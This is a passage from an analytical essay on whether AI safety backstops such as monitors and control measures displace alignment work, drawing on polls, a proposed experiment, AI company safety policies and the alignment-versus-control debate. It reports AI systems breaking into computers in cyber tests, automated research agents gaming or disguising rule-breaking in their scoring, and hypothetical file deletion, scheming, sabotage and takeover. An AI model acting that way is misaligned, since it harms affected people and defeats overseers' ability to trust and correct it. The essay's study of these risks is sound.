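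In one part of the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages and then rate the same statements again. Three passages were about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention such risks. Participants' opinions hardly moved, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. None of the passages was about a backstop, but the result suggests that a page of text on any topic may not change experts' minds much. Researchers would probably learn more by giving experts a decision to make than by asking for their opinions again.

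### Bans, guardrails and data centres

Polls can show whether people give up a strict measure when offered a milder one. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. It found that 57% chose to ban new data centres in their community when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules.

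The pollsters didn't randomise this comparison. All 1,007 voters in the sample answered both questions about a ban (AI Policy Institute, 2026, detailed tables). The institute did split its sample at random for some items, but it links those splits to its questions about federal oversight. Between the two ban questions, voters also had to choose between data centres with rules and data centres without them, and 73% chose rules. Some may then have picked rules again partly to be consistent.

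The main problem is that the two questions offered different alternatives to a ban, and randomising wouldn't have solved that. A voter might like data centres with rules best, a ban second and data centres without rules least. She would choose the ban in the first question and the rules in the later one without changing her mind. To show that the prospect of rules makes people care less about a ban, pollsters would have to offer everyone the same two options and vary only what people had heard beforehand.

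Opinions about data centres are also a poor guide to opinions about AI safety. The option with rules included help for workers who lose their jobs, so some voters may have chosen it for that reason. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that the share of Americans opposed to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Many people seem to object more to the data centre itself than to the AI it runs.

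The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) for the same poll include a comparison closer to alignment, involving a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves it would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of respondents chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory guardrails, such as measures to stop AI from evading human control. The guardrails aren't quite a backstop, because developers could meet some of the requirements by making the system itself behave better. But the 42-point drop shows how much support a demand for proof of safety can lose when a milder option is available.

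This also reflects a change in the alternative, so it doesn't show that anyone became less worried. But it matters to a regulator who wants to require alignment work, because many voters may accept an off switch if a company offers one instead. The poll gives no reason to expect a loss of support if the regulator proposes both together.

Voters seem to want both. Besides the 86% who agreed that there should be an off switch, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, so at least 68% agreed with both statements. However, people often agree with a statement when they hear no argument against it, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two measures. The US government's survey on geoengineering had the same weakness.

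In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, left control to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one affected people's choices. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation, a difference about four times as large as for either of the other features.

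The experiment treats safety as a single goal, so it can't show whether people would accept less alignment work in return for a better off switch. It does suggest one way a backstop might reduce support for safety in general. People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation, so a backstop that made AI seem less risky might weaken that preference. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary how risky AI seemed to people, so the link could have another cause.

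Their method would also work well for backstops. Researchers could ask people to choose between AI companies that differ in how much they spend on alignment and whether they have a tested shutdown system. The choices would show whether people treat the two as substitutes or complements.

### An experiment on news of a backstop

None of these studies told a random group of people about an AI backstop and then measured how much alignment work they wanted. An experiment could do this with the company that has a new monitor for its AI agent. All participants would read the same description of the company and its agent, and then one of three texts of equal length.

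| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No information | A text about the company's new offices |
| Balanced | The monitor caught nine in ten harmful actions in tests. It did worse on very technical tasks, and staff have to review its alerts. |
| Optimistic | The monitor caught nine in ten harmful actions in tests. The company is confident that its customers are now protected. |

The balanced and optimistic texts give the same success rate, so any difference in their effects would come from the optimistic text's tone and missing warnings rather than from a better monitor. The optimistic version matters because Raimi and colleagues found the clearest loss of support for emissions cuts after a very optimistic text, and companies usually describe their products optimistically.

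Half of the participants in each version would also read a short message about alignment. It would say that the monitor works best when the agent rarely misbehaves, because staff can investigate only a limited number of alerts. Comparing the six resulting groups would show whether this message can undo any harm from the news. The 2024 US geoengineering survey combined its two messages in a similar way.

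A version stating that the company has no monitor would be worth adding, since people may assume that safeguards exist. Comparing it with the balanced version would show the effect of the monitor itself, while comparing the balanced version with the version that gives no information shows the effect of hearing about the monitor. A funder deciding whether to build a backstop needs the first comparison, and a company deciding whether to announce one needs the second.

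### What participants would decide

The main outcome should be how participants divide $100 million among alignment research, other safety work, product development and payments to investors. In every version, the company has already paid for everything it has, so the monitor doesn't use up any of this money. Researchers should compare the dollars spent on alignment, not its share of the safety budget.

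Participants would then decide whether to release a more capable agent now or after three more months of alignment testing. They would also decide whether the agent may make bank transfers or run overnight with nobody watching. These decisions would measure risk compensation, which the budget would not measure.

At the end, participants would estimate how many of the agent's next 100 harmful actions would succeed. If people who read the optimistic text gave much lower estimates than those who read the balanced one, that would suggest the optimistic text had made them overestimate the monitor. This question has to come last because asking it before participants set their budgets might make them think harder about the risk.

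Using imaginary money weakens the experiment, so some participants should play for real money. The researchers could pay them according to the alignment-effort model, in which the cheapest choice is 4.6 units of alignment work without a backstop and 2.3 units with a backstop that catches 90% of failures. Participants would choose how much alignment work to do, and a random draw would decide whether their alignment and their backstop failed.

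This would show whether people cut alignment work and whether they cut too much. A participant who went from 4.6 units to 3.5 would be cutting less than the model predicts. One who dropped to 1 unit would be relying too much on the backstop, and would face a failure rate nearly four times as high as under the model's recommendation. Some relaxation would be sensible here, as it may be for a real company, whereas relaxing was always a mistake in the game that Andrews and colleagues designed.

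### How many people it would take

The experiment should be large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If most people's alignment budgets fell within about $20 million of the average, so that the standard deviation was $20 million, an effect of this size would be $2 million out of the $100 million. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. The number of people needed in each group is then

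n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

- 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, which chance alone would cross 5% of the time.
- 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the effect.
- 0.1 is the size of the effect in standard deviations.
- The 2 is there because both of the groups being compared vary by chance.

Six groups of 1,570 people make a total sample of 9,420, and adding the version with no monitor would raise it to 12,560. This sample would be much larger than those in most of the geoengineering experiments. The 2024 US survey had about 630 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations.

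If the balanced text had no measurable effect on the alignment budget in groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.07 standard deviations, or ±$1.4 million. The researchers could then rule out a larger average fall among people like those they tested.

Testing both the balanced and the optimistic text against no information would take more people, about 1,900 per group, to avoid raising the risk of a false alarm. Testing whether the alignment message undoes the effect of the optimistic text is harder still, because it means comparing one difference with another. With 1,570 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect this only if the message changed the effect by at least 0.14 standard deviations. Researchers should therefore choose one main comparison before they collect any data.

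The effect could be larger than 0.1 standard deviations, however. The alignment-effort model predicts that participants with a monitor would spend half as much on alignment as those without one. If those without one spent $40 million, the difference would be $20 million, or one standard deviation, and about 16 people per group would be enough to detect it. The large sample is needed to detect small shifts among the public, but a small sample of developers would be enough to test whether they respond as strongly as the model predicts.

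### Who should take part

Members of the general public are the easiest people to recruit, but most will never set an alignment budget. Their answers would mainly help a regulator predict whether news of a backstop would weaken public support for alignment requirements. Developers and officials make the more directly relevant decisions, and they may react differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education levels and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others.

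Recruiting 9,420 developers would be very hard. Dreksler and colleagues offered AI researchers the equivalent of $50 each, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. At those rates, the full experiment would take about 152,000 invitations and $471,000 in payments. Only 17.5% of the researchers in their sample worked in industry, and fewer still would have had any say over a budget.

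Researchers could detect smaller effects with the same number of developers by asking each one to set two alignment budgets, one for a company with a monitor and one for a similar company without. Developers differ a lot in how much they want to spend on alignment, and comparing each developer's two answers removes most of that variation. If the correlation between the two answers was 0.7, about 470 developers would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 3,140 split between two groups. With 100 developers, the experiment could detect an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations.

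However, people who see both companies may guess what the experiment is about. A manager who knows that researchers are looking for moral hazard might keep the two budgets equal to look responsible. To check for this, the researchers could randomise which company each person sees first and analyse the first answers separately, since people give those before seeing a second company.

Employers could help with recruitment, but they shouldn't choose who takes part. A company that wants permission to rely on its monitor has a reason to send its most careful staff. Alignment researchers might defend their own field whatever they read, so participants should also include people who control budgets and release dates.

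There are even fewer officials, so the experiment should ask them about decisions that officials actually make, such as whether a company with a monitor must still spend a minimum amount on alignment and whether to approve its next release. With a few dozen officials in each group, only large effects would show up. Interviews afterwards could help explain why an official had waived a requirement.

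### What the results would mean for a decision

If participants spent less on alignment after both the balanced and the optimistic text, knowing about the monitor would itself reduce effort, and funders of such monitors would have reason to attach conditions on alignment work. If spending fell only after the optimistic text, it would make more sense to require companies to publish the monitor's failures along with its successes. If the alignment message restored the spending, adding it to every announcement would be an easy remedy for as long as people remembered it.

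Participants might also keep the alignment budget the same but release the agent earlier or give it riskier jobs. Protecting the budget would then do little good, and limits on deployment would be more useful.

A null result among the public would reassure a government that announcing a backstop won't weaken support for alignment rules, but it would be much weaker evidence about companies. Even developers who took part would be allocating a hypothetical budget, without pressure from investors or competitors. Under that pressure, a real company might cut alignment work even if the same people wouldn't do so in a survey, and the cut would show up only in the company's staffing and spending.

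## Looking for displacement in what AI companies do

If backstops displace alignment work under commercial pressure, the effect should be visible in how much money, staff and computing power AI companies give to alignment. A company's release decisions can show whether it also uses its systems more dangerously, and the wording of its safety policies can show whether it allows a backstop to replace evidence of alignment.

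### Budgets, staff and computing power

AI companies are growing so fast that a backstop could slow the growth of alignment work without causing a visible cut. Suppose a company has 100 alignment researchers when it starts planning a monitor and 110 a year later, while a similar company without a monitor goes from 100 to 140. If the first company would also have reached 140 without the monitor, the monitor has displaced 30 alignment hires. But this comparison would be weak evidence, because there are only a few leading AI companies and one unusual hiring year at either of the two could produce the same gap.

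Anthropic publishes a good deal about its safety work, but not a breakdown of the resources it puts into alignment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the models' capabilities, the results of alignment evaluations, and the safety measures in place and how well they work. The policy doesn't require the reports to include the cost of alignment work, the number of people doing it or the computing power it uses.

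Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders one useful place to look for displacement. When a report describes a safety measure, the policy requires Anthropic to keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. If the company dropped an alignment test because its monitor had improved, a later report should mention it. But a research project that never appeared in a report could end without any notice.

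Anthropic also publishes goals for its work on alignment, security, safeguards and policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before the target date. This doesn't show whether the people who built the system were moved from alignment work.

Financial documents aren't detailed enough to help much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on its filing for a stock market listing. That total doesn't separate alignment experiments from serving customers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected to how much computing power Anthropic uses to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei,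 Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. Neither was talking about the share of computing power that goes to alignment, and faster AI research could include faster alignment research.

Outside reviewers could check the missing figures if companies let them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can test a company's reasoning, but they can't tell whether its alignment team is shrinking.

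In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would be well placed to collect before-and-after figures on alignment work, if asked.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's recent releases show how safeguards can widen the use of a model. In spring 2026 the company let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released a public version less than three months later.

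The public version, Fable 5, was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. Its safeguards passed questions on some risky topics to a less capable model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had made the safeguards cautious in order to release the model "both safely and quickly", even though this meant blocking some harmless requests.

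The November versions follow the same plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because the model has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

This is risk compensation by design, since Anthropic made the model safer to use and then let many more people use it. That may well be justified, but the safeguards have to offset a large increase in users. Suppose 200 organisations have the restricted version and two million people get the public one. If every user were equally likely to cause serious harm without safeguards, the safeguards would have to prevent 99.99% of that harm to keep the total the same. A release that fell short of this could still be worthwhile, because two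 million people would also benefit from the model.

Fable's extra safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model, and they do much less about harm the model causes on its own initiative. Suppose the model deletes a customer's files without permission once in every million tasks. If a wider release increases its use from one million tasks a week to 100 million, these deletions rise from one a week to 100, and a filter for dangerous biology won't prevent any of them. A safeguard against one hazard can therefore increase people's exposure to another by allowing wider use, and the company may then need to do more alignment work than before.

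None of this shows that Anthropic did less alignment work. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing them shows how safeguards affect access but not how they affect the effort put into training. Anthropic has also kept publishing evidence about alignment alongside its releases, from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the first Mythos model in April to the alignment section of the report on version 5.2. A company that had lost interest in alignment would probably publish less, although publishing test results isn't the same as doing research to improve them.

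Anthropic's assessment of alignment did become less favorable during this period. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", and the company released the models anyway. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for version 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

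Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, such as the break-ins it disclosed in July. It had deliberately turned off the cyber safeguards for these tests, so little besides the models' own restraint protected other people's computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

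The change of rating isn't enough to support the argument a critic could make, that Anthropic accepts weaker alignment because it has safeguards to rely on. The company might have released the models at "low" risk in any case, and it responded to the incidents by announcing improvements to its alignment efforts as well as its security.

### What counts towards permission to release

A safety framework could encourage displacement if it let a company release a poorly aligned model because it had a good backstop. Anthropic's policy sets out what a developer should be able to argue once its models reach certain capability levels.

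| Capability | What the argument for safety can rest on | Role of alignment evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Blocking misuse or detecting it quickly, and protecting the model's weights from theft | None mentioned |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI with wide access to sensitive systems | At first, mainly limits on what the model can do; later, some combination of restricted access, capability tests, monitoring and evidence about the model's tendencies | One possible part of the combination |
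| Automating AI research | Similar measures to a higher standard, with much stronger security | As above, and Anthropic plans systematic alignment assessments of its own models |

It makes sense to leave alignment out of the first row, because the danger there comes from the user. The second row matters more for displacement. The words "some combination" allow a developer with excellent monitoring to make its case with weaker evidence that the model wouldn't deceive or sabotage anyone.

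These are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them alone. It promises more firmly that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the assessment is good enough.

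The policy requires Anthropic to test its models' alignment and publish the results, but it sets no score that the models must reach. This requirement is weaker than a legal minimum for alignment work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. Some of its claims are about the models themselves, for example that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Others are about what would happen if the models were misaligned. The report rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic's backstops are weakest against this second kind of misalignment, so that is where it depends most on having aligned the model.

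Combining the evidence is reasonable for a release decision, but it makes displacement hard to see. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned and the backstops would fail to contain it 20% of the time, for a total risk of 0.4%. If the next model has an 8% chance of being dangerously misaligned, but better backstops fail only 5% of the time, the total is still 0.4%. Outsiders would need to see both estimates, not just the overall rating, to know that misalignment had become four times as likely.

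Anthropic's commitments on misalignment used to be firmer. Anthropic said its earlier policy required it, once a model passed a certain capability threshold, to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to reach acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

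The change could reduce alignment work, but the cause would be competition rather than a backstop. The old wording would also have let Anthropic reduce the risk with monitoring.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first one in 2023. Similar frameworks can still differ on how far safeguards may replace evidence of alignment, so Anthropic's wording doesn't show what the rules are at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A regulator should ask each company whether it must run and publish alignment tests, and whether a model that did badly on them could still be approved if it had a strong enough monitor. Anthropic must run and publish the tests, and its policy doesn't rule out such an approval.

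### Splitting research between alignment and control

Some researchers recommend moving people from alignment to AI control, the field that tries to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. Mark Xu argued for this in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, although he spent most of his time on alignment theory. He would keep moving researchers until one more person would reduce the risk of catastrophe by the same amount in either field.

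Xu guessed that this would leave his readers split about evenly between alignment and control, and that a reader working on alignment had roughly a 45% chance of doing more good in control. If both guesses were right, about 91 in every 100 of his readers were working on alignment, and 41 of them should have moved. That would cut alignment work almost in half, which is what critics of backstops fear. But Xu favored the move because he thought control had received so little work that an extra researcher would achieve more there, not out of complacency.

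John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks control addresses the wrong danger, because it mainly guards against early powerful systems that deliberately work against their developers. Wentworth considers a different failure more likely, in which a company asks an early powerful system how to align much stronger AI and gets back research that looks sound but isn't. Because alignment research is hard to check, the company doesn't notice the flaws and builds the stronger AI. Monitoring for sabotage wouldn't help, because the system never tried to sabotage anything.

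In the discussion of Xu's proposal, Wentworth argued that work that doesn't address a bottleneck is "approximately useless". Xu replied that what matters is how much an extra researcher can reduce a risk, rather than how large the risk is. He also doubted that anyone could identify the bottleneck in advance.

Some invented numbers show why they disagree. Suppose people have an 80% chance of getting safely through the period of early powerful AI, and then a 2% chance of aligning the much stronger AI that follows. The chance that both go well is 1.6%. A perfect backstop in the first period would raise this only to 2%, while alignment work that doubled the chance of aligning the stronger AI to 4% would raise it to 3.2%.

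Now suppose the second chance starts at 50%. A perfect backstop raises the overall chance from 40% to 50%, while adding two percentage points to the chance of successful alignment raises it only to 41.6%. Control therefore looks better to someone who expects alignment to go fairly well. Xu emphasises that good control would also give people more time to use AI systems for alignment research, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

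Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which did much of the early work on control, wasn't persuaded by Wentworth that control should get less than about a fifth of safety research. He thinks that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable on most views of the risk. Wentworth later pointed out that they differ on how likely early systems are to scheme and how hard that would be to fix, and that neither of them had really argued for his estimate. The gap between a fifth and a half is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests, and neither share would end alignment research.

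Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, worries that too much effort already goes into demonstrating problems and controlling AI, when the main goal should be to solve alignment. He still supports using classifiers that flag suspicious behaviour, but thinks it is hard to be confident that they add much safety. A commenter replied that it is even harder to be confident in alignment techniques. If that is right, a company that prefers to fund what it can measure will lean towards backstops even when alignment work would do more good.

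Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of Xu's proposal, worried more about how companies would respond. He argued that better control makes misaligned AI more profitable, which speeds up the race between developers and makes a pause harder to arrange. Companies would then use controlled systems to help control stronger ones, and the arrangement would become more fragile each time. Other critics fear that containment would hide failures that might otherwise alarm people into acting.

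Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, replied that the control research he wanted to see probably had little commercial value. He accepted that if AI systems were obviously scheming, and so useless without control, control would increase their use, partly through risk compensation. He also accepted that companies might treat control as an excuse to build more capable systems, but thought they would have found another anyway. He may be right, but testing this guess about what companies would do without the backstop would take the same before-and-after figures as any other claim about displacement.

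One commenter doubted that research divides neatly into alignment and control, arguing that most of it helps with both. For example, a tool that detects signs of deception inside a model could help developers train the model or alert them after release. Greenblatt agreed, and suggested instead distinguishing between reasons for thinking a system is safe. A developer might believe that the AI couldn't do serious harm without getting caught, or that it wouldn't try.

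This is a problem for anyone counting alignment staff, because a company could move twenty people from its alignment team to its control team without changing what they do. It could also weaken alignment work without changing the size of either team, for example by putting its stronger team in charge of control. Redwood researchers recommended that assignment for dealing with risks over the next eight years, in a hypothetical company where one safety team was much more competent than the other.

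### When alignment work gets cheaper

Spending on alignment can also fall because the work costs less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

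Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that takes a model from 60% to 80% on a test, for example, closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the results were combined with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't score well by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

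For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Excluding model training, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea.

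The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. But the agents are so much cheaper that they could take several times as long and still cost less.

Chen and colleagues also ran an early test on a much stronger model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

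If costs fall like this across much of alignment work, budgets become a poor measure of displacement. In the alignment-effort model, a company without a backstop does 4.6 units of work when each unit costs 1. If the cost per unit drops to 0.1, the company does 6.9 units. Its alignment work increases by half, while its spending falls by 85%, from 4.6 to 0.69.

Suppose the company then adds a backstop that catches 90% of failures. The company goes back to 4.6 units of work and spends 0.46. Its spending is 90% lower than at the beginning, so someone who looked only at the budget would conclude that alignment work had collapsed, even though the company is doing as much as it did at first. Looking only at the amount of work would show no change since the beginning and miss the 2.3 units that the backstop displaced.

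One useful measure is how often the model misbehaves with the backstop switched off, or how often it attempts something the backstop has to block. In the budget meeting example, this means counting all the agent's harmful attempts, including those the monitor blocks. If attempts on similar tasks become more common after the company adds the monitor, the agent is less well aligned, whatever has happened to the budget. But the company may not have reduced its alignment effort, because a more capable agent can also fail in new ways.

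The savings also depend on monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on high scores could tamper with the scoring. Here a better monitor would make alignment work more productive, because a company could trust more of what its automated researchers produce.

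The agents can only work on failures that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues note that rare or unknown failures have no tests to improve against, and that failures that appear only over days of work would take much longer to study. This fits Wentworth's expectation that AI will do best where results are easy to check. A company might see its scores improve on every known failure, decide that alignment now takes few resources, and cut the researchers who look for failures that nobody can yet test for. An auditor should therefore ask how many people do that work, counted separately from the rest of the alignment team.

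## Weighing the failures that a backstop hides or postpones

Companies often discover a weakness in an AI system because something goes wrong. A warning sign is a visible, survivable failure that leads companies, governments or the public to take a risk more seriously. A backstop that prevents the damage may also prevent the warning, leaving a masked hazard, a danger that remains but causes no visible harm while the backstop works. Alignment work could then shrink, or fail to grow, without anyone deciding that the backstop could replace it.

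### The doomed climber

Three philosophers have taken this worry to its extreme. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk won't stop her from falling, so anyone who gives it to her is exchanging a few broken bones for a possible death. Safety measures for AI may be like the chalk, they argue, and they set out the argument in four premises:

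- AI will suffer a safety failure. In their definition, this is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

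Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and that a failure in the first year does 1 unit of harm, a failure in the second does 1.5, a failure in the third does 2.25, and so on. The first failure then does 2 units of harm on average. A safety measure that lowers the yearly chance to 40% raises that average to 4, because the first failure more often comes late, when it does more harm.

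### Whether failure is certain

Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimistic view that failure isn't certain. Having fewer disasters only postpones the next one, they say, so safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and because safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. Even if AI helped to improve safety as fast as it increased the danger, the balance between the two would still fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came.

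These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they aren't enough to establish the argument. Suppose the dangerous period in the example lasts only three years because alignment methods then become reliable. If we count only the first failure, the expected harm is 1.16 units without the safety measure and 1.08 with it, and the chance of having no failure at all rises from 12.5% to 21.6%. If the dangerous period lasts five years, the expected harm is slightly higher with the measure (1.64) than without it (1.53). Delay is therefore worth most when people use the time to find a lasting solution, and the philosophers' argument is stronger when a company installs a backstop and stops alignment work.

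### Backstops that limit the damage

Unlike chalk, which doesn't soften a fall, a backstop may limit the damage when a system fails. This weakens the premise that later failures are worse. If the measure in the example also cut the harm from each failure by three quarters, the average would drop from 4 units to 1, half the average with no measure.

Cappelen and colleagues call this reply mitigation. They don't object to it in ordinary cases, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release, unless the effort speeds up the development of more powerful AI. They expect mitigation to fail against the largest disasters, partly because undoing harm is harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond with a rock, but smoothing them out would take extremely fine adjustments, and deaths can't be reversed at all. This is a strong objection to relying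 on emergency responses once the harm has spread. It is weaker against a monitor that stops an agent halfway through an attack, because the monitor prevents further harm rather than undoing harm already done.

Cappelen and colleagues also worry that mitigation could make the timing of failures more variable. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year five would do 25 units of harm. If half of all failures came in year two and half in year eight, the average would still be year five, but the average harm would be 34 units. The arithmetic is right, but they give no evidence that real backstops spread failures out in this way.

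They concede that "climbing with handles could be a great idea", because a climber with handles fixed to the rock would fall less often and could also grab one on the way down. A monitor on an AI agent works somewhat like a handle. It blocks some harmful actions completely, and when it misses one, it may still catch the next and alert the staff. But a monitor that stopped small failures and not the largest ones would be closer to chalk.

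### What an early failure changes

Another reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to look beyond the first failure. One version says the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, but they consider this argument too speculative to rely on. To illustrate another version, they imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but it is obviously right because 2,000 more people live. They respond that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen anyway, and that a small disaster might make a larger one less likely. AI that seems safe may also attract more funding, which could make the worst disaster happen sooner.

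The argument depends on early failures stopping AI development or making people more careful. A climber with broken bones has to stop, but an AI company may continue after a failure. If development continues unchanged after every failure, a measure that lowers the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 40% simply cuts the expected harm by a fifth each year.

Yet Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical about learning from failure, though some people hope that we would learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one. They reply that institutions apply lessons slowly, and that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every later one. They may be right about the institutions, but if people learn little from failures, there is also much less reason to let an early one happen.

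### Failures as warnings

A more modest argument against some backstops, which doesn't assume that anyone is doomed, is that they may replace safety work that failures would have prompted. Companies and governments tend to do more about safety after a visible failure and less when nothing has gone wrong for a while. If a charity pays for a monitor that prevents a company's incidents, it may only be replacing money the company would have spent after them. Similarly, adding a second heater to a room with a thermostat mostly makes the first one run less. The company in the alignment-effort model also cut its work until the risk was back where it started, but it did so because it knew about the backstop. Here the company only has to react to what goes wrong, so it doesn't need to know about the backstop.

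This argument applies only while AI is too weak to take control from people permanently, because people can then survive a failure and respond to it. Once AI is strong enough to do that, a failure might be the takeover itself, so preventing it matters more than any warning it could give. The same monitor could therefore do little good one year and be essential a few years later. The argument also doesn't count against research on aligning much more capable systems, because that work hardly affects how many incidents happen today.

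Delaying backstops until AI is capable of a takeover, so that earlier failures can serve as a warning, would be hard to do in practice. Nobody knows when AI will reach that point, and a company that waited until then to build a monitor would be relying on one it had never used. The earlier failures would also harm people who haven't agreed to serve as a warning. Leaving out the backstop might not even produce the alarm that people hoped for, since small early failures could lead a company to fix just enough to avoid the larger ones that would have prompted governments to act.

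A backstop could also change which failures still happen. Suppose people ignore small failures, governments would act on medium ones, and the largest are irreversible. If a monitor stops nearly all the medium failures but none of the largest, people will see almost only small failures, which they ignore, until an irreversible one happens. This is mainly a problem if alignment is going badly, because a well-aligned system would cause few medium failures for the monitor to stop.

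The best reply is that a monitor can produce evidence of the failures it catches. Take the company from the budget meeting, whose agent attempts something seriously harmful ten times a year, and suppose that customers notice and report 40% of the attempts that succeed. Without a monitor, the public hears about four attempts a year. With a monitor that catches nine in ten, only one attempt a year does any harm. If the company keeps quiet about the attempts it catches, the public hears about one every two and a half years. If it publishes them all, the public hears about more than nine a year, so in this example the monitor hides failures only if the company chooses not to disclose them.

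### The Hugging Face incident

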